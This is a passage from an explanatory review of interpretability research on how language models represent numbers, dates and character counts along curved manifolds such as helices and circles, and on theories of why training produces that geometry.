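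In GPT-J's activations after the first layer, the first principal component rose roughly in a straight line from 0 to 99. A Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves, showed strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark combined the line and the waves in one formula for the activation of a number a:

h(a) = C · B(a)

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), … ] for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

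The matrix C, which they fitted by linear regression, places these nine functions in activation space. With only one period, the formula describes an ordinary helix, which circles around an axis while moving along it. With four, it describes what they call a generalised helix, made of four circles that share one axis. The circle of period 2 is only two points, one for even numbers and one for odd, because the sine of that period is zero at every whole number.

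The researchers chose the periods partly by judgement. They included 100 because its wave was large and because people write numbers in base 10. The wave of period 2 disappeared when they analysed 361 numbers instead of 360, but their later tests indicated that the model uses it.

To add 27 and 35 by the clock method, the model adds the angles on each circle:

| Period | Angle of 27 | Angle of 35 | Sum | Meaning |
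|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 180° | 0° | even |
| 5 | 144° | 0° | 144° | remainder 2 when divided by 5 |
| 10 | 252° | 180° | 72° | last digit 2 |
| 100 | 97.2° | 126° | 223.2° | 62 |

The circle of period 100 could give the answer by itself, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on it, so a small error would turn 62 into 61 or 63. On the circle of period 10 they are 36° apart, and on the circle of period 2 they are opposite each other. 62 and 162 are at the same point on every circle, so only the linear part distinguishes them.

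A model would need to place numbers very precisely on a line to add using the line alone. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's representations of numbers with an R² of 0.997 and tried to add by moving along it. This gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of sums with answers below 100, whereas GPT-J itself got more than 80% right.

### How much of addition the helix explains

To test the formula, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a model on a sum with the wrong first number. They replaced the activation at that number's token with the value the formula gives for the right number, and measured how much the logit of the right answer rose. For comparison, they did the same with the full activation, its first nine principal components, a version of the formula without the linear part, and a polynomial. The table gives GPT-J's best result at any layer, as a percentage of the best result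 with the full activation. For a modulo 2, even the full activation raised the logit by only about 1, compared with about 8 for addition, so small differences produce percentages above 100.

| Task | Helix | Circles only | PCA | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86% | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| a − 23 | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 83% | 78% | 96% | 83% |
| a × 1.5 | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% |
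| a modulo 2 | 113% | 114% | 102% | 90% |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 68% | 65% | 71% | 44% |

For addition, the helix works nearly as well as the full activation and better than nine principal components. On three of the other tasks it does worse than PCA, so the activations contain some information about numbers that the helix leaves out. Three-digit numbers seem to occupy a different part of the space, since the first principal component jumps at 100.

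The helix is unlikely to fit well merely because its formula is flexible. It still outperformed PCA on numbers left out of the fitting, and a helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no causal effect. When the researchers fitted a circle of period 100 without the numbers ending in 3, those numbers still fell about where they should, with 93 between 89 and 95. Removing the helix from the activation impaired the model's addition about as much as removing the whole activation.

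At the last token of the prompt, the activations fit a helix for the sum a + b. Kantamneni and Tegmark traced how GPT-J computes this sum. A few attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer), mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of the two numbers to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. GPT-J's mistakes also have the pattern we would expect from circles. Of the wrong numbers it gives, 46% are exactly 10 too low and 28% are exactly 10 too high.

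Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs multiply sines and cosines as in the formulas for the clock, but they could not isolate that computation. The helix of the sum fitted Llama 3.1 less well than the other two models. They thought this might be because Llama uses gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two weighted sums of its input.

### Calendar sums in base 10

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?". They confirmed that the token for the day or month has a circular representation across layers. The model combines the month with the duration at layer 18, at the last token of the prompt, but they could not reliably find a circle of months or days there until layers 22 to 25.

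On a circle of 12 months, 14 and 2 both fall at 60°, so a model that added angles on that circle could not distinguish six months after August (8 + 6 = 14) from February (2). Feucht and colleagues tested this by copying part of the activation from a calendar prompt into an ordinary addition prompt. When the calendar prompt asked which month is six months after August, the model tended to answer 14. Across all the month prompts, it gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and it never answered with a month. Prompts with the same answer but different sums, such as 3 and 15 for March, led to different numbers.

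Copying also worked in the other direction, as part of an activation from 6 + 8 made the model answer February to a question about months. The researchers also copied from month prompts that the model answers wrongly, such as "twenty months after October" (a sum of 30), into addition prompts. The model gave the month prompt's correct sum in 63% of these interventions. So when the model gets a month prompt wrong, it has often added correctly but failed to convert the total into a month.

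Feucht and colleagues trained probes on ordinary addition and found that the model represents the sum with waves whose periods suit base 10, namely 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Changing these waves in calendar prompts moved the model toward the intended day, month or hour. They had to scale the waves up to ten times their normal size, which suggested to them that the waves alone may not fully override the later computation. The extra 100 in some answers is consistent with these periods, since all six divide 100 and the waves therefore cannot distinguish 14 from 114.

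They also found neurons that do the adding. Removing 28 neurons from the layer 18 MLP, about 0.2% of its neurons, lowered accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Keeping only those 28 in that MLP gave 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups by period, and within each group the outputs add up to a vector whose angle gives the sum. In the calendar tasks, about 17 of them read one input through one factor of the gated product and the other input through the other factor, which is the kind of multiplication the clock needs. In ordinary addition, however, both factors respond to both numbers, so the neurons do not follow the textbook formulas term by term.

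These results change how to read the earlier work on weekdays. Changing the circle at the day's own token can still change the answer, because it sets the day the model starts from. But Llama 3.1 then converts the day to a number, adds in base 10 and converts the total back to a day. The answer circle that Engels and colleagues found in layer 25 of Mistral could come from a similar late conversion. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only questions that count forward, so they do not assume that other models work this way.

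### A model with a weaker helix

*Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas et al., 2026) tested periodic features in Gemma 4 12B, a newer model that writes numbers one digit at a time. At layer 43 of 48, just before the model starts its answer, the researchers searched for directions along which swapping values between two sums would swap the answers, and settled on 22. Swapping along all 22 made the model write the whole intended number 69% to 86% of the time. The 11 that best matched periodic waves produced only 23% of that effect, compared with 84% in Llama 3.1 8B.

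This limits the helix as a general account of numbers in language models, though it does not show that Gemma has no helix at an earlier stage. Kantamneni and Tegmark had already expected models that split numbers into digits to need extra machinery, and Juan and colleagues found some. Nine of the 22 dimensions affect which digit the model writes next, and the other 13 hold the number for later. When two answers shared a first digit, swapping only those 13 left that digit unchanged but changed the second digit as predicted 77.6% of the time.

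*Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that in models trained from scratch on addition, the way the tokenizer splits numbers into tokens determines whether periodic structure appears.

### Other shapes

Researchers have reported several more curved representations, with less causal evidence:

- **Years of the 20th century** form a circle in GPT-2. Engels and colleagues found it by clustering and did not intervene on it.
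- **Hours of the day** form a circle in Llama 3.1 8B. When Feucht and colleagues steered the model on questions about time, they changed the base-10 waves and not this 24-hour circle.
- **Token positions** form a helix in the position vectors that GPT-2 learned, as Adam Yedidia found in 2023. Engels and colleagues say that this helix has a causal role only because of the way attention masks positions.
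- **Numbers from 0 to 100** form a U-shape in GPT-2. Hanna and colleagues found that the shape was not causal, and they observed it for only one kind of prompt.
- **Chemical elements** form a spiral in Llama 3 70B, according to a 2025 study by Lei and Cooper. Lee and colleagues list it among the counterexamples to the strong linear hypothesis, but their table does not record whether anyone tested it causally.

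## How does a language model count characters on a curve?

Source code, old emails and court rulings often break their lines at a fixed width, so a model that predicts such text also has to predict the line breaks. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They followed a curved feature from the token vectors, where it begins to form, to the prediction that depends on it.

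In one prompt, no line is longer than 50 characters, and the unfinished last line is "element with atomic number 13, also called". That line has 42 characters, which leaves room for eight more. The next word, "aluminum", needs nine including the space before it, so the model should start a new line. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which needs four and fits.

A person can judge this by eye, but the model receives only a list of token numbers, which don't include the length of a token or the width of the lines. To study the task, the researchers took a range of prose and replaced its line breaks with new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. At every width, Haiku predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability by the third line.

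### From token lengths to a count

The vector that the model looks up for each token contains information about the token's length. Attention heads in the first two layers combine these lengths into a running count of the characters since the last line break. The attention outputs affect the count about four times as much as the MLPs do.

For example, one head in the first layer attends to the newline token that ended the previous line for roughly the first four tokens of a line, and its output pushes the count toward 5 to 20 characters. As the line gets longer, its attention moves to the recent tokens. After about eight tokens, it no longer attends to the newline, and its output pushes the count toward 40, which is about right for eight tokens of five characters each. The head then lowers this estimate if the tokens it attends to are short and raises it if they are long.

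Other heads do the same but switch away from the newline at different points. The output of each first-layer head lies almost along a single ray, and the curve appears only when the outputs are added. The five most important heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93. Heads in the second layer refine this estimate, and 11 heads from the two layers reach an R² of 0.97.

### The shape of the count

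The researchers averaged the residual stream at layer 2 for each character count from 1 to 150. Six principal components captured 95% of the variance among these averages. The averages form something like a helix in the first three components and a more complicated twist in the next three. The model therefore represents the count as a one-dimensional manifold in a six-dimensional subspace.

A linear probe would not have revealed the curve. After layer 1, it predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, but such a probe can predict well whether the count is stored along a straight line or along a curve that rises steadily in some direction.

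Gurnee and colleagues first noticed the count in the atoms of a crosscoder, which covers several layers at once. The activity of ten of its ten million atoms rose and fell smoothly as the count increased. On the word "called" in the prompt above, one active atom covered counts of about 35 to 55 and another about 45 to 65. Most counts activate two atoms, and the atoms for higher counts cover wider ranges.

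The researchers compare these atoms to place cells, neurons in the brains of mice and other mammals. Each place cell fires when the animal is in a particular part of its surroundings, so a group of them can cover a room. The atoms' ranges widen as the count grows, and brains likewise represent large numbers less precisely than small ones. The researchers call the analogies imperfect. Brains and transformers both use overlapping units to cover a continuous quantity, but that doesn't imply that they count in the same way.

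Two interventions tested whether the model uses the six-dimensional subspace. Removing the subspace's main directions from an early layer greatly increased the model's error when the next token was a newline, but had little effect on other tokens. The researchers also changed the model's internal character count at the end of the aluminum prompt. At three early layers and the last two tokens, they subtracted the average activation for the real count and added the average for another count. Doing this only within the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

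### Why the curve ripples

Storing 150 counts along a ray, though simpler than using a curve, would require either a very long ray or very small gaps between values. Small gaps get lost in noise. A long ray doesn't help much, because a transformer rescales its activations before each layer, which removes most differences in length. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would use far too many dimensions for one quantity.

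Ideally, close counts would have similar vectors and all other pairs would be perpendicular. This is easy in 150 dimensions but only roughly possible in six. The researchers worked out what happens for values on a closed loop. In a simplified version of their construction, the value at angle θ gets five coordinates:

v(θ) = (1, √2 cos θ, √2 sin θ, √2 cos 2θ, √2 sin 2θ) / √5

Every such vector has length one. For two values separated by an angle φ, the dot product is

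(1 + 2 cos φ + 2 cos 2φ) / 5

| Angle between the values | 0° | 30° | 72° | 108° | 144° | 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity on an ordinary circle | 1 | 0.87 | 0.31 | −0.31 | −0.81 | −1 |
| Similarity with five coordinates | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.20 |

With five coordinates, similarity falls faster with distance than on an ordinary circle, so nearby values are easier to tell apart. It drops below zero and then rises again, a pattern the researchers call ringing. In space, the same effect appears as ripples in the curve. As the point goes once around a circle in one plane, it goes twice around in another, so the curve bends more than a circle does. Haiku's average activations, the probes for individual counts and the directions of the atoms all show ringing.

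The researchers also simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions. Each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled all the others. The points settled into a rippled curve with the same kind of ringing. In three dimensions, the simulation gave a curve like the seam of a baseball. Modell and colleagues had already found similar curves in model representations of colours, dates and years.

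These calculations show that packing many distinguishable values into a few dimensions is enough to produce ripples, but not that Haiku's training produced them for this reason. The curve is optimal only for the pattern of similarities that the researchers chose as ideal.

### Comparing the count with the line width

Newline tokens also contain a count of the characters since the previous newline, which is the width of the line that just ended. To find how much room is left, the model must compare this width with the character count on the current line. Attention heads do this by rotating the curve for one count relative to the curve for the other, which the researchers call twisting.

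An attention head computes how much one token attends to an earlier one by multiplying the current token's activation by one matrix and the earlier token's by another, then taking the dot product of the results. If these matrices line up a count of 45 with a width of 50, and do the same for every other pair that differs by five, the head attends most strongly to the newline when five characters remain, whatever the line width.

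The five-coordinate curve above allows this, because rotating the first sine and cosine pair by an angle α and the second pair by 2α moves every point along the curve by α. Most rippled curves, including those from the simulation, have no linear map that slides them along themselves. Haiku's curve is close to one that has such a map. Sines and cosines account for at most 10% less of its variance than the same number of principal components. A straight-line code could not support the comparison between count and width, because the dot product would multiply the two and would not peak near the end of the line.

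Gurnee and colleagues found this alignment in attention heads they call boundary heads. In the residual stream, the direction for a count and the direction for the same width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After one boundary head's matrices transform these directions, the maximum similarity is close to 1 and occurs where the count is slightly smaller than the width. A random head in the same layer shows almost no such structure.

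A single boundary head can't clearly distinguish every number of remaining characters. The first one studied produces similar outputs when 5 and when 17 characters remain. Two more heads in the same layer use different offsets, so their outputs change most over other parts of the range. Each head's output varies almost along a line, but the sum of the three outputs traces a curve in two dimensions, with the numbers of remaining characters evenly spaced along it. Here too, removing the two-dimensional subspace mainly affected newline predictions, and moving the activation within it changed whether the model predicted a newline.

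### Deciding whether the next word fits

About 90% of the way through its layers, the model represents the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so we can picture them as the two coordinates of a point. "Aluminum" in the example above is at (8, 9), with eight characters left and nine needed, while "tin" is at (8, 4). A straight line through the points where the two numbers are equal separates the words that fit from those that don't.

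The researchers found such a flat boundary from the average activations and tested it on real text. It separated the places that needed a newline from the others with an AUC of 0.91, so if we pick one place of each kind at random, the boundary ranks them correctly 91% of the time. Some errors come from reducing the decision to three dimensions, and others from Haiku's uncertainty about the next word.

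The researchers did not work out how Haiku combines the widths of several earlier lines into one limit, or how it handles words made of several tokens. They tested whether the model takes the probability of every word that is too long to fit and adds it to the newline's probability. Haiku's predictions at the end of a line did not fit this when they compared them with its predictions for the same text without line breaks.

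### Two descriptions of one mechanism

The same steps can be described with atoms alone. Some atoms represent ranges of the count, others represent ranges of the line width, and pairs of them activate atoms for "close to the end of the line". Later atoms combine this with the next word to predict or suppress a newline. The researchers found the mechanism from a graph of how the atoms influence each other.

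Both descriptions can be true because they refer to the same activations. The two or three atoms active at any moment give a local position on the curve. A curve rebuilt from the ten atoms closely follows the real one, with slight kinks near each atom's direction. The match is approximate because the atoms do not reconstruct the activations perfectly.

A description in atoms can be correct and still hide a simpler structure. If ten atoms cover the count and another ten cover the width, describing how a boundary head compares them could take 100 separate interactions, while the geometric description needs one rotation. Gurnee and colleagues call this extra length a "complexity tax."

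The geometric account took much more manual work. It was possible only because the researchers could label every token with its character count, so the approach is harder to apply to a concept that nobody knows how to measure. They also needed the atoms to find the right quantities. Their first attempt, which used only probes and patching, made little progress because they were looking for a mixture of the token's position and the line width, which the model does not represent cleanly.

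Gurnee and colleagues trained dictionaries of three sizes and found atoms covering very similar ranges in all three, which suggests that the ten atoms are not an arbitrary way of dividing up the curve. The division was not entirely fixed, however, because some ranges had several atoms, such as one that was active at any line width and another that was more active on wide lines.

### Disturbing the count

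If the heads measure from the last newline, drawing their attention elsewhere should disrupt the count. The researchers looked for other kinds of text that might do this. In git diffs, which list changes to code, some of the counting heads also attend to the characters "@@". These mark the start of a changed section, where it can make sense to restart the count.

Inserting "@@" into the aluminum prompt while keeping the line lengths the same disrupted the model's newline prediction. The heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one also attended to "@@". The researchers compare this to visual illusions in which arrows at the ends of a line change how long it looks, though they do not claim the causes are the same.

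To check how specific the effect was, they tried 180 pairs of characters. Most pairs moderately lowered the probability of a newline from its original 0.79, and the newline usually remained the most likely token. A few pairs, mostly code symbols or delimiters, had a much larger effect. In general, pairs that drew more attention away from the newline also changed the prediction more. The effect also appeared in a second task, where Haiku had to identify the shorter of two texts. The test supports the account of the counting heads because that account predicted where the mechanism would fail.

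### What happened in open models

Outside researchers cannot inspect Haiku's activations, so they first checked whether open models have the same structure. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated many of the measurements on 1,000 documents with lines of up to 150 characters. The table shows the layer at which a linear probe best predicted the character count, and the share of variance among the average activations explained by three principal components.

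| Model | Best layer | Probe R² | Variance in three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0.79 | 97.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5 | 0.85 | 95.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11 | 0.87 | 93.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18 | 0.49 | 98.2% |
| Pythia 410M | 6 | 0.72 | 97.4% |
| Pythia 160M | 3 | 0.74 | 95.4% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.36 | 78.8% |

The ordered, helix-like curve reappeared in the models with strong probe results. Unlike in Haiku, the best layer was never among the first two, and three dimensions usually held most of the structure. The shapes in the next three dimensions were less consistent.

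Size alone did not determine which models could do the task. The largest GPT-2 model predicted 19.7% of the line breaks correctly, while the much smaller Pythia 410M predicted 63.8%. T-Tech suggests that the training data matters, particularly how much text with such formatting it contains.

In Llama, Qwen and Gemma 2, the helix made one turn in about 155 characters. The test used 150-character lines, so the length of the turn may reflect the chosen range as much as the models. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found evidence for this in Llama 3.1 8B. An ideal helix explained 69% of the variance in the curve's three coordinates for counts from 20 to 150, but only 18% when counts up to 300 were included. The curve did not make a second turn in those three dimensions.

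T-Tech also examined publicly available SAEs for Llama, Gemma 2 and GPT-2. Many of the atoms that varied most with position were active over a limited range, and their peaks were spread across almost the whole line. One atom in Llama, for example, was most active near character 62. The selected atoms spanned a subspace that contained nearly all of the curve in Llama and Gemma 2, but less of it in GPT-2.

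Automatic labels, which a language model writes from text that activates an atom, often sounded plausible but missed these atoms' role in tracking position. The Anthropic researchers had the same trouble when they read examples themselves. They saw dozens of atoms that seemed vaguely related to newlines, and could tell them apart only by measuring their activity on text with controlled line widths. A label based on a few examples can therefore miss a numerical pattern that is clear in a plot of the atom's activity against the count.

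T-Tech's measurements were correlational, but Todd and colleagues tested causation in Llama 3.1 8B. Removing the three main components at layer 5 increased the average error from 7.6 to 22.5 characters on lines of 150 characters. Removing random directions had no such effect. They then trained the model to bring its activations closer to an ideal helix, without training it on line breaks. Across line widths up to 300 characters, this reduced the average error from 13.5 characters to 7.3. Ordinary training on the task reduced it to 4.6.

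The helix explains only part of this improvement. Training the model to store the count more accurately along a single direction, with no helix, reduced the error to 7.9. Copying just the improved helix coordinates into the original model reduced it only to 12.9. Removing the three directions that the researchers used to define the helix had little effect on lines of up to 150 characters, unlike removing the three principal components. Llama uses the subspace that contains the count, but a three-dimensional helix does not fully describe what it uses there.

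The boundary heads have a close match in a larger model. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked Llama 3.1 70B to write sentences of a given number of words. They found three heads in layer 18 whose combined output grows as the sentence approaches its target length. One head is most active fairly early in the sentence, one in the middle and one near the end.

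The same heads work when the prompt does not state a length. The researchers gave the model two random strings of equal length and let it predict where a third would end. They then replaced the activations at the closing marks of the first two strings with those from a prompt with shorter strings. The model then predicted that the third string would end near the shorter length, so the closing marks store the target length much as newlines store the line width in Haiku. The target lengths and current positions lie on two curves that the heads align, and the similarities show the same ringing.

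Two of the three researchers also worked on the Haiku study, so the replication is not fully independent, but it extends the finding to another company's model and to other tasks. Probes built from the heads' outputs were also active near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences and cells in text tables, although the researchers did not intervene on those examples.

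## Why would training produce curved features?

GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B all arrange days or months in a circle, although different companies trained them. The most developed explanation starts from how often words occur together in text. It uses some algebra but no facts about transformers.

### A circle from word counts

Suppose a model gives each day of the week a vector, and the dot product of two days' vectors depends only on how far apart the days are. Let it be 1 for a day with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring days, and 0.1 for days two or three apart. In the table of all these dot products, the rows for Monday and Tuesday are

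1, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.5

0.5, 1, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1

Each row is the previous row shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moved to the front. A matrix with this pattern is called circulant. To find the principal components, we need its eigenvectors. An eigenvector here is a list of seven numbers that the matrix only multiplies by a constant, called the eigenvalue.

Number the days j = 0 to 6 and try the wave cos(2πkj/7), which goes through k cycles in a week. The matrix gives the same weight to the values d days before and d days after each day, and

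cos(a + b) + cos(a − b) = 2 cos a · cos b

So the wave comes out unchanged except for a factor:

λₖ = 1 + 2(0.5) cos(2πk/7) + 2(0.1) cos(4πk/7) + 2(0.1) cos(6πk/7)

The sine wave with the same k has the same factor, so the eigenvectors come in pairs.

| Cycles per week | Eigenvalue | Share of variance after centring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the same value for every day) | 2.40 | removed |
| 1 | 1.40, for both sine and cosine | 61% |
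| 2 | 0.72, for both | 31% |
| 3 | 0.18, for both | 8% |

PCA first subtracts the average vector, which removes the constant component. A day's coordinate on each remaining component is its entry in the unit-length eigenvector times the square root of the eigenvalue. For day j, at angle θ = 2πj/7, the first two coordinates are 0.63 cos θ and 0.63 sin θ, so the days lie on a circle in calendar order. The next two, 0.45 cos 2θ and 0.45 sin 2θ, bend the loop out of its plane.

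The symmetry produces circles, but the days follow calendar order only if similarity also falls as they get further apart. If days two apart had a similarity of 0.5 and adjacent days only 0.1, Monday would sit between Wednesday and Saturday on the largest circle.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, connect this algebra to training. Word embedding models such as word2vec learn one vector per word from how often pairs of words appear near each other. Earlier work by Karkada and others had shown that these vectors follow the leading eigenvectors of a matrix whose entries are approximately

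log( P(i, j) / (P(i) · P(j)) )

Here P(i, j) is the probability that words i and j occur together, and P(i) and P(j) are their separate probabilities. If the entry for two months depends only on the time between them, the months' part of the matrix is circulant. This is roughly true in Wikipedia, where the entries fall about exponentially as that time increases. The predicted curves matched both word vectors trained on Wikipedia and the internal activations of language models.

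### Sequences with ends, and maps

Ages do not wrap around, so the youngest and oldest have neighbours on only one side, and the matrix is not circulant. Karkada and colleagues solved this case for similarity that falls exponentially. The components are still sines and cosines, but they no longer complete a whole number of cycles.

Let x run from −1 for the youngest age to 1 for the oldest. If similarity falls slowly as the age gap grows, the first component is close to sin(90° · x), and the second is close to cos(180° · x) at half the size. The youngest, middle and oldest ages then lie near (−1, −½), (0, ½) and (1, −½), on an arch instead of a closed loop. Later components add ripples, which Gurnee and colleagues attributed in Haiku to packing many values into few dimensions. Wikipedia vectors for historical years follow the predicted curves, although PCA produces arches from many kinds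 of smooth data.

For the 48 contiguous US states, the researchers assumed that co-occurrence depends only on the distance between the states' centres, and computed the components numerically. The leading components varied slowly across the map, and so did the leading components of word vectors, text embeddings and language model activations.

They also deleted every entry in the Wikipedia matrix for two months occurring together. With a vocabulary of 25,000 words and 1,000-dimensional vectors, the months still lay in order on a circle. They left out May, which has other meanings. They explain the result by the fact that many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more with December than with August, and "beach" the other way round, so the order of the months can be recovered from how often each occurs with other words. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the circle,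 but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

The theory covers models with one fixed vector per word. It does not describe how a language model's representations of the months become more circular from layer to layer when the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month.

### When a network keeps the circle

A non-linear network has another option. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues pushed unrelated features apart and removed the remaining interference with ReLU. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, studied what happens when the features are related. They recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred in each passage of Wikipedia text, and trained autoencoders to compress this list into m numbers and rebuild it. Before the ReLU, the rebuilt value for word i is

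‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ

where f is 1 for a word that is present and 0 otherwise, w is a word's vector, and the sum runs over all the other words j. This sum is the interference. When words are unrelated, it is noise. But "December" often appears in the same passages as "Christmas", so interference from "December" helps to rebuild "Christmas". With m = 1,000, the vectors for the months formed a circle, and a linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98.

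This arrangement also needs smaller weights. To filter out interference, each word needs a vector of about length one, so the squared lengths sum to roughly the number of words. Projecting the data onto its m principal components needs a sum of only m. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, therefore favours the circle.

The advantage disappears as the network gets more dimensions. With 12 synthetic features correlated in a cycle, the autoencoder formed a circle when m was below 6 and opposite pairs when m was between 6 and 10. At m = 12, every feature had its own perpendicular direction. In the Wikipedia models, the months stopped forming a circle at a smaller m than the Roman numerals did. The value of m at which a circle disappears therefore depends on the concept, and we cannot tell from the autoencoders where a language model falls on this scale.

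Networks can also form circles without correlations in the data. They do so in modular addition, where each pair of numbers can appear exactly once, so that no two numbers occur together more often than others. Prieto and colleagues found that a map can form without correlations too. They trained a small network to predict the direction from one US city to another, using 1,000 cities and showing each pair once. A linear probe recovered the coordinates of held-out cities with an R² of 0.98. Removing the two coordinate directions reduced accuracy from 98% to 22%, while averaging out everything else left it at 93%.

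In these cases the network needs the quantity itself for its calculation, and it can find a direction by subtracting two coordinates. The researchers suggest telling the two causes apart by checking whether the pattern in which items occur together in the data matches the shape. Both causes could apply to weekdays in a language model, since neighbouring days occur together in text and the model also answers questions about dates.

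### Distance along the curve

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) starts from similarity between concepts rather than from word counts. It treats a feature as a set of values with a distance between any two of them. If the values are dates, for example, the distance could be the number of days between them.

They make two assumptions. Values and directions in activation space correspond one to one, and a small change in value produces a small change in direction. For nearby values, cosine similarity is also a smooth function g of the squared distance d², and it falls as the distance grows. If u and v are the unit vectors for two nearby values,

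‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2(u · v) = 2 − 2g(d²) ≈ −2g′(0) · d²

because g(0) = 1. Each short step along the curve is therefore √(−2g′(0)) times as long as the step in the concept. Adding up the steps gives their main result, that length along the curve is proportional to distance in the concept. The straight-line distance between two far-apart points need not be, so the curve can bend through extra dimensions without changing the result.

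The bends may also be useful to the next layer. If an activation stores only a value z, no weighted sum in that layer gives z². A weighted sum can give z² and other functions of z when the activation follows a curve through more dimensions as z changes. Modell and colleagues suggest this as a reason for the bends but did not test it.

They tested the main result on colours and dates in an OpenAI text embedding model, and on the years of the 20th century in GPT-2. To estimate length along the curve, they linked each point to its nearest neighbours and measured the shortest route through the links. For dates, this length had a correlation of 0.97 with distance around the year, but the fit for colours was weaker.

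GPT-2 represented the years in almost perfect order, but the distances between them didn't match the plain difference in years well, because recent years were farther apart. Replacing each year with log(2019 − year), which counts back from GPT-2's release, raised the correlation to 0.99. This scale was not chosen in advance, so the result is weaker support than it would otherwise be. The method is also sensitive to noisy data. One false link can create a shortcut across the curve, and the researchers often had to remove such links by hand.

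The smoothness assumption conflicts with the exponential similarity that Karkada and colleagues used. If similarity is exp(−d/σ), where σ sets how slowly it falls, then ‖u − v‖² is about 2d/σ for small d. Halving d shortens ‖u − v‖ only by a factor of √2, so the measured length of the curve grows without limit as the steps get finer. Keeping only the first few waves makes the curve smooth again. The two accounts can therefore predict the same low-dimensional plot but different fine structure.

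### What prediction requires

In 2024, researchers derived a shape from the task of predicting the next token, and then found it in a trained network. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, generated training data with hidden Markov models. Such a model has a few hidden states, moves between them at random, and emits a token at each move. An observer who sees only the tokens can at best assign a probability to each state. This list of probabilities, η, is the belief state. After a token, it becomes

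η′ = ηT / (sum of the entries of ηT)

where entry (i, j) of T is the probability of emitting that token while moving from state i to state j.

One of their processes, Mess3, has three states and emits the tokens A, B and C. The belief starts at (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), and an A moves it to (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). A second A raises the first probability to about 0.97, while a B instead gives about (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). Every belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about the state, and the reachable beliefs form a fractal.

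Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with a 64-dimensional residual stream on the tokens alone. A linear map from the last layer's activations to the triangle reproduced the fractal, which emerged gradually during training. The fractal still appeared when they fitted the map on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the points collapsed to the centre.

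A second process emits two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 exactly when the first two differ. Some beliefs about its state give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for later ones. Distances between the transformer's representations matched distances between beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. The layers together contained this geometry, though no single layer did. The last layer only has to predict the next token, so it can drop information that matters only for later ones.

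These experiments used at most five hidden states and did not test whether the transformer updates its beliefs using the formula. Prediction does not require the linear format, since a hand-built transformer had already solved the second task without it.

Later work extends the theory. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) interprets attention as moving information within the space of beliefs. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) uses a broader class of hidden Markov models, in which one vector for the context determines the probability of every continuation. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports belief geometry in Qwen3.5-9B, an ordinary language model, when its prompt contains only a sequence from such a process. For every process except Mess3, the beliefs could be predicted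 more accurately from the activations than from the true next-token probabilities. Because this geometry depends on a new sequence in the prompt, word counts from the training data are unlikely to explain it.

Haiku's character count is also hard to derive from word counts, because it is not a word in the text. The prediction account explains why the model must represent different counts differently, but not why they lie on a curve. If the count is known exactly, each of the 150 beliefs is a corner of a 149-dimensional version of the triangle, and all corners are equally far apart. A model with fewer dimensions available has to compress this shape. Shai and colleagues expected the same problem with natural language and left open which information the compression would keep.

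### Places and dates that look straight

Some continuous quantities seem to need no curve. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) trained linear probes on the Llama 2 models to predict, from names, where places are and when historical figures died. For the 70B model, R² was 0.91 for places around the world and 0.84 for historical figures, but only 0.36 for places in New York City. Non-linear probes did hardly better. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as strong evidence that space and time are represented linearly, "or at the very least are linearly decodable".

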